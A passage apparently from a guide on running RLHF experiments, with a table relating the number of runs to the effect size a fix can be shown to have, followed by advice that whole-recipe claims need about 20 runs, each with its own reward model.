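| 1 | 4 $s$, if $s$ is known from other work | 98% | The fix can work: it did in this run. Any lead over the baseline may be chance. |
| 3 | 3 $s$ | 71% | The fix has a large effect, if all the runs agree and the gap dwarfs their spread. Small gains remain undecided. |
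| 10 | 1.3 $s$ | 31% | The fix changes the average by a stated amount, with an interval, for this task and these models. |

Ten runs may not be enough to support a claim of a 2-point improvement. In the earlier example with new reward models and policies, that claim took about 20 unpaired runs per recipe. If the claim is about a whole RLHF recipe, every run counted in the table needs its own reward model.
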